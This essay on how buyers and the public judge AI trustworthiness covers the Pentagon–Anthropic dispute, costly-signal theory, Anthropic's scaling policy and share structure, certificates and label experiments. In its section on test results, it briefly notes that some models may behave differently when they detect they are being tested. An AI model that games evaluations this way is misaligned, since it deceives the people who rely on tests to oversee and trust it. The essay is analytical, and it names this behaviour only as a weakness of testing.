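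In Washington, the majority accepted a different reason for distrust. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from performing national security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). On this reasoning, Anthropic's commitment to its own principles was part of the problem. The Pentagon did not accept the principles behind Anthropic's restrictions, and it had little reason to doubt that Anthropic would keep those restrictions, since the company had just given up a valuable customer rather than drop them.

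AI's unpredictability is a less convincing reason to single out Anthropic. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that, at a hearing in May, Katsas said the model might not work as the government wanted and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box". Both remarks would apply equally to competitors' models. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who later dissented, sharply criticised Hegseth's decision at the same hearing.

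The Washington ruling may not be final. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still going on in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the panel for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words suggest that the law addresses other threats. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

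If the ruling stands, other suppliers will have to consider how the government might view their own restrictions. CCIA, a technology industry association that supported Anthropic in the case, warns in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision leaves contractors more uncertain about what counts as a supply chain risk. A developer that trains its model to refuse dangerous requests might reassure the public and its insurer, but then have to persuade a military customer that the model won't refuse anything the customer needs.

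## When a signal is evidence of trustworthiness

Every company that sells an AI system wants buyers to think the system is trustworthy, even if the company knows it isn't. Buyers therefore face a problem that Michael Bacharach and Diego Gambetta described in *Trust in Signs* (2001). The qualities that make someone trustworthy, such as honesty, are hidden, so a trustor has to judge them from observable signs, which a dishonest trustee can often copy. Bacharach and Gambetta called the hidden qualities *krypta* and the observable signs *manifesta*.

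In *Trust and the Performative Construction of Markets*, Beckert (2005) uses a simple game that shows why dishonest trustees are tempted to copy the signals of honest ones. If the trustor refuses to deal, both sides get 0. If the trustor trusts and the trustee behaves honestly, each gains 1. If the trustee cheats, the trustor loses 1 and the trustee gains 2. The trustee gains from being trusted either way, so honest and dishonest trustees both want to send signals that win trust.

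### Signals that don't pay to copy

Bacharach and Gambetta took their solution from the economist Michael Spence, who studied how employers use diplomas to pick out good workers. A diploma is evidence of ability only if weaker candidates find it harder to earn. More generally, a signal separates honest senders from dishonest ones if it meets two conditions:

- For an honest sender, it costs less than the benefit of being trusted.
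- For a dishonest sender, it costs more than that benefit.

Suppose a hospital wants to buy a tool that looks for cancer in scans, and the developer offers to pay $100,000 for every cancer the tool misses. Over the life of the contract, a good tool might miss 20 cancers, costing its developer $2 million, while a bad tool might miss 120, costing its developer $12 million. The table shows what each developer would have left after these payments, depending on how much the contract is worth to that developer.

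| Developer | Cost of the guarantee | Left from an $8 million contract | Left from a $15 million contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a good tool | $2 million | $6 million | $13 million |
| Has a bad tool | $12 million | −$4 million | $3 million |

When the contract is worth $8 million, only the developer of the good tool gains by offering the guarantee, so the offer is good evidence about the tool. When the contract is worth $15 million, both developers gain by offering it, and the hospital learns nothing from the offer. The hospital could fix this by asking for $200,000 per missed cancer, which would raise the cost of the guarantee to $4 million for the developer of the good tool and $24 million for the other developer.

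Even then, the guarantee is evidence of trustworthiness only if the developer expects to pay. A company that will probably be bankrupt before anyone discovers the missed cancers can promise any sum. An overconfident developer might also sincerely offer the guarantee for a bad tool, because the offer depends on what the developer believes.

Another weakness of a signal with a single up-front cost is that faking it becomes more worthwhile the more often it can be used. If a certificate would cost $12 million to obtain by deceit, it isn't worth faking for one $8 million contract, but it is worth faking for two.

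Honest and dishonest senders can also face the same cost but gain different amounts from being trusted. Przepiorka and Diekmann model trustees who differ in how much repeat business they expect in *Temporal Embeddedness and Signals of Trustworthiness*. For example, an honest developer might earn $3 million a year from a hospital, with an 80% chance each year of renewing the contract, and so expect $15 million in total (3 ÷ 0.2). A developer that cuts corners might make $5 million once and then lose the customer. A signal costing between $5 million and $15 million would be worth sending only for the honest developer.

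Przepiorka and Diekmann tested their model in laboratory experiments in the United Kingdom, Russia and Switzerland. Most of their predictions held, but giving trustees a chance to signal did not raise overall trust, and lowered it under some conditions. They think this was because many participants who stood to gain by cheating behaved honestly anyway, and signals are less useful when most people are already trustworthy.

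Beckert doubts that signals are as dependable in practice as the theory suggests. He cites Partha Dasgupta's point that a dishonest trustee may invest more in signals than an honest one. For example, a developer that saves money by skipping safety tests has more to spend on looking safe.

### How much a passed test should raise confidence

Few signals separate good systems from bad ones perfectly. When some bad systems send the same signal as good ones, Bayes' rule gives the confidence that the signal justifies:

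P(good | pass) = P(pass | good) × P(good) ÷ [P(pass | good) × P(good) + P(pass | bad) × P(bad)]

Suppose a buyer thinks a system is as likely to be good as bad, and that 95% of good systems and 30% of bad ones pass a test. Out of 100 good systems and 100 bad ones, 95 good and 30 bad would pass. A system that passes therefore has a 76% chance of being good (95 ÷ 125).

If the developers of bad systems learn what is in the test, and 80% of bad systems now pass, the probability that a passing system is good falls to 95 ÷ 175, or 54%. That is hardly better than the even odds the buyer started with. Good systems pass as often as before, but their developers get less credit for it.

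Failing the compromised test would still be informative, because only 5 of the 25 systems that fail it (20%) are good. A buyer could therefore keep using the test to reject systems after it has become nearly useless for choosing them.

The starting odds matter too. If only one system in ten is good, a system that passes the original test has a 26% chance of being good, rather than 76%.

Developers can raise the pass rate of bad systems without meaning to deceive anyone, for example by training them on questions similar to those in the test. Some models may also behave differently when they detect that they are being tested.

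### Cheap talk, disclosure and silence

*Cheap talk* is a statement that takes no money or effort to make and that the listener can't check, such as "we take safety seriously". A careless developer can say this as easily as a careful one, so a buyer usually learns very little from it. Cheap talk can be informative when the speaker has no reason to lie. A developer who warns a hospital that its tool works badly with a certain scanner is probably telling the truth, because the warning could cost the developer a sale.

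A costly signal is more convincing because lying would be expensive. In *verifiable disclosure*, the trustee instead hands over information that the trustor can check. For example, a developer might let a hospital test its tool on the hospital's own past scans. This may cost the developer almost nothing, but the hospital would find out if the tool was bad.

When developers can easily disclose a fact and buyers can check it, silence can be informative too. Suppose five developers have tools that are 95%, 90%, 85%, 80% and 75% accurate, and each can prove its figure. If all of them stay silent, a buyer might assume that each tool has the average accuracy, 85%. The developers of the two best tools would then publish their figures. The average of the remaining three is 80%, so the developer of the 85% tool would publish as well. The last two tools average 77.5%, so the developer of the 80% tool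 would also publish. Only the developer of the worst tool has nothing to gain by publishing, so buyers can infer from its silence that its tool is the 75% one. Economists call this process *unravelling*.

The argument depends on the buyer knowing that the developer has the figure and could share it. Real companies are often silent for other reasons. They may never have run the test, or they may be protecting trade secrets, patients' privacy or details that would help an attacker. Silence is more suspicious if a company publishes most of its results but leaves out one it must have.

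### Four ways of making a signal costly

CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, applied the idea of costly signals to AI in a 2023 report. It defined them as statements or actions for which the sender will pay a political, reputational or monetary price if it backs down. The report distinguishes four kinds by when and how the sender pays:

| Kind of signal | When the sender pays | Example in AI |
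|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, if it breaks a public commitment | A public promise to test models |
| Sunk costs | At the start, with no way to recover the money | A large investment in testing facilities |
| Instalment costs | Repeatedly, in the future | Continuing checks on AI systems, or accounting for the chips in data centres |
| Reducible costs | At the start, but it can earn the cost back through its later actions | Investment in models that are easier to interpret |

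These kinds of signal fail in different ways. A company gives up little when it makes a public promise, so the promise is evidence only if breaking it would hurt the company. A testing facility is expensive to build, but a rich company might build one for show and ignore the results. Instalment costs, such as paying for regular independent audits, give an insincere company more chances to drop out and observers more chances to notice. An investment in interpretable models benefits a company only if it uses what it learns, so it should appeal more to a company that intends to.

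CSET warns that audiences can misread signals, and that companies may think about costs differently from governments. Openness can also conflict with privacy and security.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic tried to constrain its own future decisions in September 2023, when it published its first Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy set out safeguards that Anthropic would need before its models reached certain levels of capability, such as being able to help make biological weapons. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if the safeguards were not ready in time. On February 24, 2026, it replaced the policy with a version that contains no promise to pause.

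Anthropic's promise to pause looked like strong evidence of trustworthiness because pausing alone would have been very expensive. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, argue that an actual pause would have been "a credible signal" that Anthropic thought the risks were serious. A pause might also have pushed others to act.

In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons for the change:

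- *The thresholds were ambiguous.* Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that they were low-risk. But passing those tests didn't show that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies were also inconclusive, and more powerful models were available before the studies ended.
- *Governments had moved slowly.* Anthropic had hoped that evidence of dangerous capabilities would persuade other companies and governments to act together.
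- *The later safeguards might be impossible for one company.* It cited a RAND report that describes the highest standard of protection against theft of a model as "currently not possible".

Competition was also a reason. One executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

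Williams and Freund describe a further problem with the old policy. Anthropic itself judged whether a model had reached a threshold. Saying yes could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause, so Anthropic had a reason to say no. A commitment like this can make a company's other statements less reliable, because being honest about the model can now hurt the company.

Critics mostly focused on how firm the promise had seemed. Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had said it might drop key commitments if rivals didn't adopt similar ones. But he acknowledged that people could easily have thought the company was "binding ourselves to the mast". Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the company was binding itself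 in this way. Mowshowitz quotes Habryka at length in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* and argues that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* objected that a company hasn't committed to pausing if it can change the commitment at any time.

The text of the policy partly supports each side. Williams and Freund report that the first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened this exception to cover any rival about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anyone who read the footnotes closely could have seen that the promise was conditional, but Williams and Freund say Anthropic did not correct the widespread impression that it was binding.

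The promise was a weaker signal than it looked, because the only penalty for dropping it was damage to Anthropic's reputation. That penalty may have been enough in 2023. By the end of 2026, investors valued the company at around $1 trillion, so the benefit of dropping the promise had probably grown much faster than the penalty. The hospital's guarantee weakened in the same way when the contract grew from $8 million to $15 million.

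The withdrawal is weaker evidence of bad faith than some critics suggest. A sincere company might conclude that if it paused alone, less careful rivals would take the lead, and an insincere one would want to keep going, so both might have dropped the promise. Anthropic also announced the change before it had to choose between pausing and breaking its word. Even Habryka thought it was right to abandon the old policy, though he thought people should hold the company accountable for breaking a promise. Still, it seems reasonable to give less weight to the company's next similar promise. Anthropic lists three more versions of the policy between April and May 2026. Frequent revision may be sensible for a young policy, but it makes any one provision harder to rely on.

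Mowshowitz is more hopeful about stands a company takes now than about stands it says it will take later, and he credits Anthropic for its stand in the Pentagon dispute. This fits the theory, since Anthropic had given up a customer. But the dispute was about how customers may use a model, so Anthropic's behaviour in it is much weaker evidence of whether the company would ever stop building one.

The new policy relies more on disclosure. Anthropic will publish reports on the risks of its models every three to six months, along with a list of safety goals, and will publicly grade itself on those goals. It also kept its existing safeguards. Sam Bowman, who works at Anthropic, said the new commitments include "a lot more verifiable transparency". Williams and Freund welcome the reports but point out that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress, decides what to redact, and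 requires independent review only in narrow circumstances. Until outsiders can check more of what Anthropic publishes, much of it is closer to cheap talk than to verifiable disclosure.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, thinks the policy focused on the wrong risks from the start. She says in the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector* that it concentrated on future catastrophes and neglected harms from current products, such as ordinary chatbot errors. If she is right, a user worried about those errors would have learned very little from Anthropic's promise, even if the company had kept it perfectly.

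### Who controls Anthropic

A company's structure can also be a signal. Founders who give an independent body power over them make it harder for themselves to change course later, and founders who secretly planned to put profit first would give up more by doing this than sincere founders would.

Anthropic's filing to go public in October 2026 set out such an arrangement. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that it divides control between two special shares:

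- The *Long-Term Benefit Trust*, whose members include the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, holds a share that lets it elect a majority of the board.
- A company owned by the seven co-founders holds a share with 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else, including the election of the remaining directors.

Neither share gives its holder any of the company's profits. Ordinary shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote, according to the filing.

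KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* says the aim is to protect Anthropic from investor pressure so that the company can do what it says is best for humanity. The filing describes the founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, which must balance investors' interests against a wider good.

The founders' voting power is weak evidence of good intentions, because founders with many different motives like to stay in charge. Lichtenberg reports that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the US in 2025 had more than one class of stock. The trust could be better evidence, because a founder who mainly wanted control would avoid giving outsiders the power to choose most of the board. That depends on whether the trust can really overrule the founders.

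The trust elects four of the seven directors and the founders can elect three. But the board's nominating committee can reject the trust's choice for one "designated" seat and let employees vote on it instead, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026). Without that seat, the trust would freely choose only three directors, the same number as the founders. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and a co-founder, sits on the nominating committee, KSL reports. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them.

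Outsiders have also had difficulty checking the arrangement. Earlier in October, loops (2026) noted in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that the agreement governing the trust was not public, and presumed but couldn't confirm that a large majority of shareholders could dissolve the trust. There may be ordinary legal reasons to keep the agreement private, but a company that wants credit for limiting its own power has a strong reason to publish the terms.

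Each co-founder has also pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic shares. This would be a much greater sacrifice for someone who mainly wanted money, although each founder's remaining 20% would still be worth roughly $3 billion if the company were worth $1 trillion. The pledge is little evidence of whether they want power, because the special share lets them keep their votes however many ordinary shares they give away.

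### "Not a safe AI company"

On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a group of scientists, legal scholars and technology executives published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. They wrote that Anthropic warns of the dangers of self-improving AI "yet races to build it first", and uses "safety branding" to court investors, employees and the public. They concluded that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company".

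In signalling terms, they were accusing Anthropic of mimicry. They said that its rivals were racing too, but that only Anthropic presents itself as a safety company and uses that reputation for commercial and political gain.

*‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit that organised the statement, accused Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while presenting it to investors as an advantage, dropping its unilateral commitments to pause, and lobbying to weaken AI safety bills. Mowshowitz's reading of the share filing supports the first charge. He describes self-improving AI as Anthropic's core business plan and says the company claims it will lose to rivals without self-improving AI.

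Anthropic argues in its defence that a safety-minded company has to compete to influence the others. A spokesperson told Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, that the company wants "a race to the top on safety", in which AI companies compete to be safer. Some evidence supports this. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within months of its first policy. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have now done so, but worry that some of them will use Anthropic's retreat as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

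The defence is hard to test by watching what Anthropic does, because the accusation predicts much the same behaviour. A company would build powerful models and talk about safety whether it sincerely wanted to lead the field safely or used safety as a brand. Better evidence would come from occasions when safety and commercial success clearly conflict.

The signatures are also a signal, but some are stronger evidence than others. The signatories include AI safety researchers and people who want AI built as fast as possible, so it is hard to dismiss the statement as the view of one faction. But a mathematician or a novelist risks very little by signing, and most of them have no special knowledge of the company. Some signatories run AI companies of their own. A safety researcher who might otherwise hope to work at Anthropic risks more, which makes that signature stronger evidence. Even so, a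 long list of names adds little to the charges, which readers can check against the policy and the filing.

### When AI makes a signal cheap

Careful writing used to be a fairly good sign of effort. A supplier that sent a hospital a detailed, well-organised proposal had probably spent time on the hospital's problem. Dishonest suppliers could do the same, but the effort would have limited how many hospitals they could approach.

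Suppose a tailored proposal takes 40 hours to write. A supplier with a serious interest in one hospital can spend that long on it. An opportunist who expects most hospitals to refuse might need to approach 500 of them, which would take 20,000 hours, or about ten years of full-time work. If an AI system cuts the time to five minutes per proposal, all 500 take about 42 hours. The proposals may look as careful as before, but they now take too little time to keep opportunists away.

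The same thing can happen to any signal that was credible mainly because the text took effort to write. A cover letter, a personal apology, a long product review or a 60-page safety report no longer shows that anyone spent much time on it.

Beckert described a similar process in 2005. As trustees realise how much signals matter, they invest more in them, and trustors find it harder to tell the signals apart. Trustors also become more suspicious, so trustees need ever more polished ways of appearing trustworthy. AI could speed this up, because it makes polished signals easy to produce.

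Some of this loss is welcome. Good prose was always partly a sign of education and fluency in the language, and AI helps honest people who lack either to write well. A small developer who has built an excellent tool but writes badly may now be judged more fairly.

Other signals still require money or time, even with AI. AI makes a guarantee easier to write, but the developer of a bad cancer tool would still have to pay for the cancers it missed. A long record of satisfied customers also takes years to build, though AI makes fake testimonials easy to produce. A hospital that no longer learns much from a developer's safety report can ask for the test records behind it. AI could invent those too, so the hospital would need a way to check that the tests took place.

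## Relying on the word of colleagues, labels and certificates

Few people who depend on an AI system have tested it themselves. A patient may use a melanoma classifier because a doctor recommended it. The doctor may have recommended it because the hospital bought it, and the hospital may have bought it because it had a certificate. Each of them may be right to rely on someone else's judgment, since testing takes time and skill that most people lack. But the patient's trust is only as well founded as someone else's checks, and the patient usually can't see who did them or what they checked.

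### How one judgement becomes the next person's cue

Schlicker and colleagues distinguish *primary cues*, which come directly from a system, from *secondary cues*, which come from someone else's judgement of it. The error rate that a hospital measures in its own trial is a primary cue. A certificate, a colleague's recommendation and a review in an app store are secondary cues. They call the four steps from cue to judgement the micro level of their Trustworthiness Assessment Model. At the macro level, each person's judgement produces new cues for other people.

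Trust in a medical classifier, for example, might begin with its developers, who test it and publish an accuracy figure. A certification body reads the figure, perhaps runs its own tests, and issues a label. A hospital's managers see the label and announce that they will adopt the classifier, and doctors notice that their colleagues seem happy with it. Information also travels back to the developers, as when a user's bug report lowers their opinion of their own product and leads them to fix it.

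Secondary cues save a great deal of work, but they can mislead. Some are deliberately false, like the data in Volkswagen's emissions scandal. Others are honest mistakes, such as a colleague's praise for a system they don't understand. A cue can also be true but incomplete. Suppose a developer gives a certification body only the overall accuracy of a skin cancer classifier. If 5 in every 100 marks are cancerous, a classifier that called every mark harmless would be 95% accurate but miss every cancer.

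Even a complete and honest report reflects the standards of the person who made it. A manager might call the classifier a success because it reduced costs, and a doctor might take this to mean that it misses few cancers. Neither is wrong about the facts, but the doctor now trusts the classifier for a reason the manager never gave. This can happen again each time someone passes the report on.

### Vouching and guaranteeing

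A recommendation is more convincing if the person who makes it stands to lose something. Paterson (2022), in *Trusting on Another's Say-So*, describes two ways to put something at stake:

- Someone who *guarantees* a thing or person states that others can rely on it, and promises to compensate them if it fails.
- Someone who *vouches* for a person states, from their own dealings with that person, that others can trust them. The voucher also accepts a loss of their own, comparable to the trustor's, if the person lets the trustor down.

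Paterson's example is a friend who recommends a stranger, Sam, to look after your cat. If the friend promises to pay you for anything that goes wrong, she is guaranteeing Sam. If she stakes her friendship with Sam on Sam doing the job well, she is vouching for Sam. Leaving her own cat with Sam as well would have a similar effect.

A guarantee is some evidence of reliability, and it also reduces the loss to the person relying on it if something goes wrong. It works less well when money can't make up for the loss. A guarantee might persuade someone to let a stranger move their cheap furniture but not their family heirlooms, and no payment can compensate a patient who has died. Vouching can become more persuasive as the stakes rise, because the person vouching also risks more.

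On Paterson's account, people can vouch only for agents, so a manufacturer can guarantee a toaster but can't vouch for it. By the same reasoning, strictly speaking, a doctor can't vouch for a melanoma classifier, though she could vouch for its developers if she had worked with them. This fits the view of some philosophers that people can rely on an AI system but not trust it.

Paterson also thinks it odd to vouch for something because someone else has vouched for it, since a person who vouches is supposed to offer first-hand experience. Yet many recommendations of AI systems work this way. A colleague who says "I've heard it's very good" has no first-hand experience of the system and loses almost nothing if it fails.

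Institutions have more to lose. Paterson points out that institutions that vouch for others often exist almost entirely for that purpose, so serious damage to their reputation could end them. A certification body risks its reputation in much the same way, but that doesn't mean it would compensate a patient whose cancer a certified tool missed.

### Advisers between a bank's AI and its clients

André Hanelt, Manuel Wiesche, Alexander Benlian and Oliver Hinz studied financial advisers at a large European bank, which they followed over time. The bank introduced EVA, a robo-adviser, which is software that gives investment advice or invests on a client's behalf. The advisers had to decide whether to trust EVA with clients who already trusted them. TU Dortmund's *Publication in MIS Quarterly* summarises the study.

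The advisers were in two minds about EVA. It might perform well, but they couldn't see how it worked. It might also complement their work, or it might replace them. Their trust developed in three stages:

1. *Avoiding the risk.* Advisers emphasised EVA's imperfections and prevented clients from interacting with it.
2. *Safeguarding against it.* They allowed EVA into their work in a controlled way, with people on hand to support clients.
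3. *Accepting it.* They experimented with EVA themselves and combined its service with their own.

At each stage, the advisers considered how EVA would affect their relationships, including those with clients, and then changed those relationships. Hanelt and his co-authors conclude that the social setting shaped the advisers' trust and that its influence came before trust in the technology itself.

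The advisers apparently did not experiment much with EVA themselves until the last stage. If so, clients in the first stage heard about EVA's flaws from people who had little experience of it and some reason to fear for their jobs. The warnings may still have been correct, but a client would have found it hard to tell whether an adviser was giving a professional judgement or protecting their job. The study covers only one bank, so advisers elsewhere may not go through the same stages. The advisers' eventual acceptance of EVA also does not show that it gave good advice.

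Mayer, van den Broek and Karačić describe experts who can no longer overrule an AI system's decisions but still have to present them to clients. The experts tried to rebuild their authority by helping clients understand and accept the decisions. Because the experts have to present a decision whether or not they agree with it, a client learns little from their explanation about whether the decision is good, but could easily mistake it for an endorsement.

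### Students who trusted the tutor

*Verified, not generated* (Dang and Nguyen, 2026) describes a compulsory first-year economics course at a UK university. For the second half of the course, the lecturer made podcasts, study guides and answers to common questions with Google's NotebookLM, which generates material from documents the user uploads. A graduate teaching assistant who led the students' tutorials checked everything against the course materials and revised or regenerated anything vague or irrelevant. The students received the material with her name and the label "AI-generated and academically verified".

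After the exam, a research assistant collected comments from 36 students. Many had been sceptical of AI-generated material until they saw who had checked it. "I don't trust an AI. But I do trust my GTA," one said. Another took the material seriously when she saw the name of someone she had spoken to in tutorials. Some students said they could stop listening for mistakes and concentrate on learning. One said the label made him more critical, because he could ask deeper questions instead of wondering whether the material was right.

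The tutor was in a similar position to Paterson's voucher. She knew the material first-hand and risked her standing with the students if it turned out to be wrong. Dang and Nguyen think an unknown checker's name might carry less weight, but they did not test this.

They also compared the exam marks of 85 students from that year with those of 85 from the year before, when neither half of the course had AI material. Average marks out of 50 rose by 0.73 for the second half of the course, which had the checked material, and fell by 1.61 for the first half. Marks for the second half were therefore 2.34 higher than expected from the change in the first. The share of students scoring below 60% was 24.7 percentage points lower than expected, and about three-quarters of the average gain came from the lowest-scoring fifth of students.

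Dang and Nguyen argue that weaker students benefit most when someone else checks the material, because they are the least able to spot errors themselves. This is plausible, but the students also got new podcasts and quizzes, which might have helped just as much without the label. To separate the two effects, the study would have needed a group that received the same material unchecked.

The tutor estimated that producing and checking each week's material took about 30 minutes. Since each set included a ten-minute podcast, this left about 20 minutes for everything else, so the checking may have been fairly light even in this careful trial. Dang and Nguyen warn that a label can stay in use after the checking behind it has become cursory. A tutor can't check ten times as much material in the same half hour, even though AI can produce it at almost no extra cost. Dang and Nguyen recommend keeping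 a record of who checked what, and when.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Several endorsements are usually more convincing than one, but only if they rest on separate evidence. Suppose a hospital thinks a classifier is as likely to be good as bad, then learns that the classifier has a certificate, that another hospital recommends it and that a respected doctor speaks well of it. Suppose also that 95% of good systems and 30% of bad ones would get each endorsement, so a good system is about 3.17 times as likely as a bad one to get it.

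If the three endorsements are independent, Bayes' rule lets the hospital multiply these ratios. Since 3.17 × 3.17 × 3.17 is about 32, the odds that the classifier is good rise from even to about 32 to 1, a probability of 97%. Out of 1,000 good systems and 1,000 bad ones, 857 good and 27 bad would get all three endorsements.

But perhaps the certification body relied on the developer's test, the other hospital relied on the certificate, and the doctor had heard that the other hospital was pleased. All three endorsements then depend on one test. Of the same 2,000 systems, 950 good ones and 300 bad ones would pass that test and receive all three endorsements, so the hospital should be only 76% confident that the system is good.

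| Separate tests behind the three endorsements | Confidence that the system is good |
|---|---|
| One | 76% |
| Two | 91% |
| Three | 97% |

A hospital that counted the single test three times would think it had a 3% chance of buying a bad classifier, when the real chance was 24%. The mistake is easy to make because the endorsements look separate when they come from different people. Even separate tests can share a flaw. For example, two testers who both use mostly images of light skin could miss the same problem.

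Endorsements can also hide contrary evidence. A hospital whose own small trial went badly might buy the classifier anyway because three others approve of it. The next hospital would see this purchase as a fourth endorsement, even though the buyer's only first-hand evidence was unfavourable. Buyers can therefore benefit from asking endorsers what they tested themselves. A doctor who has compared the classifier's results with biopsies from 200 of her own patients may be a better guide than ten doctors who have only heard good things about it.

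### Experiments on labels

A label is a secondary cue meant for people who won't read the evidence behind it. Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for roboadvisors*, tested whether labels affect trust and investment. They asked 520 people, recruited online in Germany, to imagine inheriting €100,000 and decide how much of it to let an adviser at an online bank invest. The rest would go into an account and lose value to inflation and charges.

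Each participant was assigned one of four advisers:

- *FinBot with no label.* Participants learned nothing about how anyone had checked this robo-adviser.
- *Certified FinBot.* The TÜV, a German testing organisation well known for inspecting cars, had supposedly certified that FinBot followed appropriate processes. The description added that this did not ensure that FinBot worked correctly.
- *Formally verified FinBot.* A mathematical proof supposedly guaranteed that FinBot delivered the results it was meant to. The description added that this did not ensure appropriate processes.
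- *Holger Müller.* He was a human adviser with professional training and a certificate.

| Adviser | Trust (1 to 5) | Dependability (1 to 7) | Average investment | Median investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FinBot, no label | 3.16 | 4.43 | €51,673 | €50,000 |
| FinBot, certified | 3.06 | 4.45 | €54,454 | €50,000 |
| FinBot, formally verified | 3.04 | 4.41 | €56,020 | €65,000 |
| Human | 3.27 | 4.72 | €59,696 | €62,500 |

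The labels barely changed how much people trusted or mistrusted FinBot, or how dependable they thought it was, but they did affect how well people thought they understood it. On a five-point scale, people rated their understanding at 2.95 without a label and 3.30 with the formal verification label, although the description of the proof revealed very little about how FinBot chose investments.

The median investment was €15,000 higher with the verified FinBot than with the unlabelled one. Tausch and colleagues see this as a hint that labels affect behaviour even when they don't affect stated trust, but I think the hint is weak. The average investments differed by only about €4,300, while individual investments typically varied by around €31,000, so chance could easily explain the gap. Many people also chose round sums, which can make a median jump. Slightly more people invested nothing with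 the verified FinBot (7.5%) than with the unlabelled one (5.4%).

Half the participants then learned that their investment had gained 10% a year over five years, and the other half that it had lost 3% a year. The result mattered far more than any label. The average dependability rating was 4.91 after a gain and 3.42 after a loss, even though participants had been told that market conditions were partly responsible.

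The labels may have done so little for several reasons. The money was imaginary, so participants had nothing to lose, though news of a gain or loss still affected them strongly. They may also not have understood what formal verification was. Finally, all four advisers worked for the same bank, which may have left little for a label to add. Jonaityte (2026) argues that a link to a bank can suggest good governance and accountability, and so make people trust the same advice more.

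Participants may also have believed what they read. The description of the certified FinBot said that the certificate did not ensure that it worked correctly, so it was reasonable to trust it no more than the unlabelled one. Ignoring the proof is harder to defend, but even a proof that FinBot respects a client's attitude to risk would not show that it makes money.

Earlier experiments have produced conflicting results. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues, 2025) cites one study in which certification labels raised trust in AI and another that found no such effect. Research on seals for online shops is also mixed. Kim and colleagues found no effect on trust in 2008, while a different team led by Kim found a strong one in 2016. In surveys that Tausch and colleagues cite, however, about 71% of investors who had used robo-advisers said such credentials were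 very important when choosing a financial adviser.

One proposed explanation for the mixed results is a "trust tipping point", which Adam and colleagues suggested in a study of website seals. As Tausch and colleagues describe it, a label raises trust in something that seems fairly untrustworthy, but has no effect above a certain threshold. In Fischer and colleagues' description, however, labels work best for moderately trustworthy systems and less well at either extreme.

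Neither version explains the FinBot result very well. Average trust in the unlabelled FinBot was 3.16 out of 5, close to the middle of the scale, so a label seems to have had plenty of room to raise it. The threshold might be lower than 3.16, but unless researchers specify it in advance, they can use the theory to explain almost any result.

Labels can also confuse people who work with AI. Fischer and colleagues showed 16 people, most of whom had built or trained AI models, colour-coded labels like those on washing machines. Interviewees liked being able to compare models at a glance, but some misunderstood the ratings. One thought "robustness" meant that a model rarely makes things up, when it meant that the model could withstand deliberately altered images. Interviewees generally favoured an independent issuer but couldn't agree on who it should be. Nearly half worried about bias, for example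 that someone might bribe the issuer or manipulate the system.

### What a certificate covers

People often talk about certified AI as if all certificates meant the same thing. They can cover a product, a process or a company's management system:

| What the certificate covers | What it might show about a melanoma classifier | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Product | Version 2.1 is at least 90% accurate on a stated set of images | How well it works on other patients or after an update |
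| Process | The developer followed a set procedure for testing it on different skin colours | Whether the results were any good |
| Management system | The company has staff who assess risks and deal with complaints | Whether this particular classifier works |

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, belongs in the last row. It requires an organisation to set a policy for AI, assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, monitor performance and correct problems. The standard is voluntary, and outside bodies can certify organisations that follow it. A company could meet the standard and still sell a classifier that is only 80% accurate on dark skin, if it had assessed that risk and decided to accept it. The certificate is better evidence that the company would notice a problem and have a procedure for handling it than that its classifier is accurate.

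Duenser and Douglas (2023), in *Who to Trust, How and Why*, use the term *procedural trust* for trust that rests on such rules. A company signals its trustworthiness by announcing that it follows certain procedures, and this works if both sides accept those procedures as legitimate. This helps explain why people sometimes use a product from a company they distrust. But rules can also make a company seem less trustworthy, since people may think it behaves well only because it has to.

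The EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to complete a *conformity assessment* before selling them in the EU. The assessment covers both the system and the provider's quality management. The provider then signs a declaration and adds the CE mark, which indicates that a product meets EU rules.

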